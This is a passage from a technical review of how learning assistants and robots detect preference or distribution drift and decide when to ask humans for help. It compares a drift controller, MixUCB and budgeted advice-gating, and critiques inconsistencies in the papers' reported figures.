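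The best lightweight response depends on what has changed. The controller compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 earlier ones and tracks the model's confidence to estimate whether the inputs have changed, the right answers have changed, or the change affects only a subgroup. Lamaakal and colleagues measured beforehand how much each response helps in simulated drifts. When the right answers had changed, requesting answers lowered the later error rate by 7.5 percentage points, and adapting without them lowered it by 3. When the inputs had changed, requesting answers lowered it by 2.5 points, and adapting without them lowered it by 7.

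The first case is more worrying for an assistant. Kate's requests for a drink look the same before and after she switches to coffee, so comparing inputs doesn't reveal the change. Adapting without answers could even do harm, because the method trains the model to be more confident about recent inputs and so could make an agent surer that Kate wants tea.

The controller therefore runs audits. It requests the correct answers for a random sample of the latest 1,024 cases and adds a margin for chance to the error rate. If the total is at most 20%, it chooses a response that takes few resources. If it is higher, the controller hands cases over at once and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version. Like the random checks in Christiano's oversight scheme, these audits don't depend on how confident the model is.

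Lamaakal and colleagues compared different kinds of drift using small photographs with artificial changes. Detection time is the number of steps from the start of the drift to the first alarm, and recovery time is the number of steps until the error rate is back at 20% or below.

| Drift | Detection | Recovery | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 steps | 58 steps | 21.2 |
| Gradual, fast | 16 | 63 | 21.5 |
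| Gradual, slow | 19 | 72 | 20.6 |
| Recurring, short cycle | 14 | 61 | 22.8 |
| Recurring, long cycle | 15 | 60 | 21.9 |

A system that only raised alarms detected the sudden drift almost as quickly, after 16 steps, but took 185 steps to recover. A controller without the audit-based safety rule detected it after 14 steps and recovered after 84. Most of the delay therefore came after the alarm. Adapting at every step brought recovery in 66 steps, but its cost was 52.0, more than twice the full controller's.

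These figures should be read with caution because they don't fit the paper's own definitions. A recovery time of 58 steps means that the error rate was above the limit for 58 steps, and each of those should count as a safety violation, but the paper reports zero violations. Under the audit formula, even an audit with no errors would fail the 20% limit, because the largest audit uses 64 answers and the margin alone is then about 30 percentage points. Passing would take at least 173 answers. A controller that followed the formula exactly would keep handing cases over forever, like the meal robot after the fall in allergies.

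Even with a usable margin, an audit would be a poor measure of risk in the first rounds after a drift, because it estimates an average over 1,024 cases. If the meal robot served everyone and the share of people with allergies jumped from 5% to 40%, this average would pass the 20% limit only after about 440 rounds. The margin would trigger the alarm sooner, but the average can be within the limit while the current risk is twice the limit.

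### Confidence that never reopens the question

Some methods for deciding when to ask work for a stable user but fail for a changing one. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) is an example with a strong guarantee. For each action, its learner keeps a range of rewards consistent with the evidence so far. It finds the action with the highest possible reward and asks an expert if that action's range is at least as wide as a threshold, *Δ*.

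Suppose the reward for one way of picking up food is between 0.5 and 0.9, and no other way can be worth more than 0.8. The learner chooses the first way because its highest possible reward is larger. With *Δ* = 0.5, it acts without asking because the range is only 0.4 wide. The chosen action is worth at least 0.5 and no alternative can be worth more than 0.9, so the learner gives up at most 0.4. In general, as long as the ranges contain the true rewards, an action the learner takes without asking is worse than the best one by at most *Δ*.

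A lower threshold is safer but requires more help. The upper bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*Δ*², so halving the threshold quadruples the bound. In a test with data from robot-assisted feeding, Su and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. Even if the guarantee applied there, it would permit a method of picking up food that succeeds 50 percentage points less often than the best.

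They compared three kinds of expert feedback on synthetic data, again with five seeds. When the learner saw only which action the expert took, it stopped asking for help after about 100 rounds. When it also saw the resulting reward, or saw the rewards of all actions, it stopped in fewer than 30. Unlike a standard bandit learner, it never had very low average rewards on the rounds it handled alone. But the simulated expert often chose badly, so the total reward with the first two kinds of feedback was lower than the standard learner's.

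All of this assumes that the reward function stays the same. If the user changed in round 150, the learner would already have stopped asking. It would still see the rewards of its own actions, so it would have evidence of the change. But in the linear model that Su and colleagues analyse, the width of a range depends on how many similar cases the learner has seen, not on how well it predicted them. A series of rewards lower than it predicted wouldn't make it ask again. ConformalDAgger's interval and PEARL's uncertainty estimate do grow after unexpected results.

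An outdated estimate can also mislead a rule that weighs the burden of asking a question. In Pathak and Krishna's example, a robot that has just failed should ask only if its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If drift lowers that likelihood from 90% to 30%, a robot that still assumes 90% won't ask, and it loses the equivalent of 2.45 retries per failure on average. A learned rule for when to ask, which Jiang and colleagues study, has the same weakness if its training data predate the change.

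### Questions that run out before the change

An assistant that can ask only a limited number of questions may also have none left when it needs one. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, study a learner that can buy advice within a fixed budget. It predicts what the advisor might reply, estimates how much the reply would improve its performance, and subtracts a margin for error. It asks the advisor when the result is at least the price of the advice.

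In a small pilot, they moved the goal in a simulated grid halfway through training. The learner could store advice and reuse it later, which saves money but risks following outdated instructions. They compared three policies for stored advice, with five seeds each:

| Stored advice | Episodes until recovery | Final return | Questions after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
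| Expires after a set time | 108.0 | −0.12 | 1.2 |
| Discarded when it fails a certificate | 150.0 | −0.81 | 1.0 |

The certificate uses the learner's own estimates to check whether the stored action still looks nearly as good as every alternative, but those estimates can be as outdated as the advice. Shihab and colleagues report this as a negative result because the certificate did not detect the new goal quickly enough to justify discarding advice this way.

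They add that the learner had effectively used up its budget before the goal moved, so the three policies had little chance to differ. The 150 episodes may not be a recovery time. With the certificate, the final return was the same as the poor return before the change, which suggests that the run ended at 150 episodes without recovering. The other two final returns have margins of more than ±0.7, so the ranking is also uncertain.

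Their main experiments, in which the task stayed the same, show how a sensible schedule for asking questions can leave a learner unprepared for a later change. In one navigation task, the learner could ask a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for advice. Over 60 episodes and 20 seeds, it asked about 75 questions and achieved an average return of 0.122, compared with 0.093 for never asking. Asking at every step took about 3,400 questions and lowered the return to 0.056, because bad advice kept overriding the choices of a learner that was improving by itself.

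But the learner's careful timing made no measurable difference compared with asking the same number of questions at the start. Asking early works well when the task is fixed, because the learner can use the answers for longest. If the task changes later, a learner that asked all its questions at the start has none left when the old answers become wrong.

Shihab and colleagues propose reserving part of the question budget, or letting it refill at a steady rate, but have not yet tested this. Suppose an assistant may ask 50 questions in 1,000 rounds. If it gets one question every 20 rounds, and unused questions expire, it can always ask within 20 rounds after a change. If it may ask whenever it likes, it could use all 50 early on and have none left after a later change.

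Their learner also decides separately whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it, using the certificate as a safety filter on each reply. When they deliberately corrupted half of the replies, the filter let through 47–48% of the corrupted ones and 64–67% of the correct ones. Without the filter, the learner followed every reply and earned a slightly higher return, because rejecting about a third of the correct replies lowered the return more than blocking about half of the corrupted ones raised it. Blocking bad advice would matter more if it could injure someone, which it couldn't in this task.

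The version of the asking rule with a mathematical guarantee never led the learner to ask in practice, because its margin for error was about 2.14, more than any reply could be worth. Shihab and colleagues got their useful results with a much smaller margin fitted to data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Which failures the methods address

The methods solve different parts of the recovery problem, and each relies on a source of feedback that an assistant may not have.

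| Method | Failure it addresses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ConformalDAgger | The learner is confident in an outdated belief | People who intervene unasked and answer every request |
| Drift-to-Action controller | Nobody complains about mistakes, or nobody acts on an alarm | Correct answers for a random sample of cases |
| MixUCB | The learner takes risky actions to gain experience, or learns nothing from hand-overs | Preferences that stay the same |
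| Paid-advice rule | The learner wastes money on needless questions | A budget that lasts until after the change |

None of them prevents an irreversible mistake in the first round after an unannounced change. To prevent one, an assistant needs either a guarantee about asking for help that covers rare disasters or a limit on what it can do without approval.

In MixUCB, Su and colleagues emphasise that a learner that ignores the expert's choices might never become confident and could keep asking indefinitely. The meal robot has this problem because it learns nothing when a carer takes over. If carers told the robot after each hand-over whether the resident had an allergy, it would detect the change when the allergic share falls from 40% to 5% after 500 rounds.

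How soon the robot detected the change would depend on how much past data it used. A robot that averages all its data would need 3,000 rounds to bring its estimate down to 10%, at an extra loss of 1,500. A robot that uses only the last 50 results would need 43 rounds, at an extra loss of about 21. False alarms would no longer be permanent either, because a robot that stopped serving by mistake would keep receiving results and could start again. However, reporting takes up the carers' time. If they reported on only one hand-over in five, chosen at random, the robot would need about 215 rounds instead of 43.
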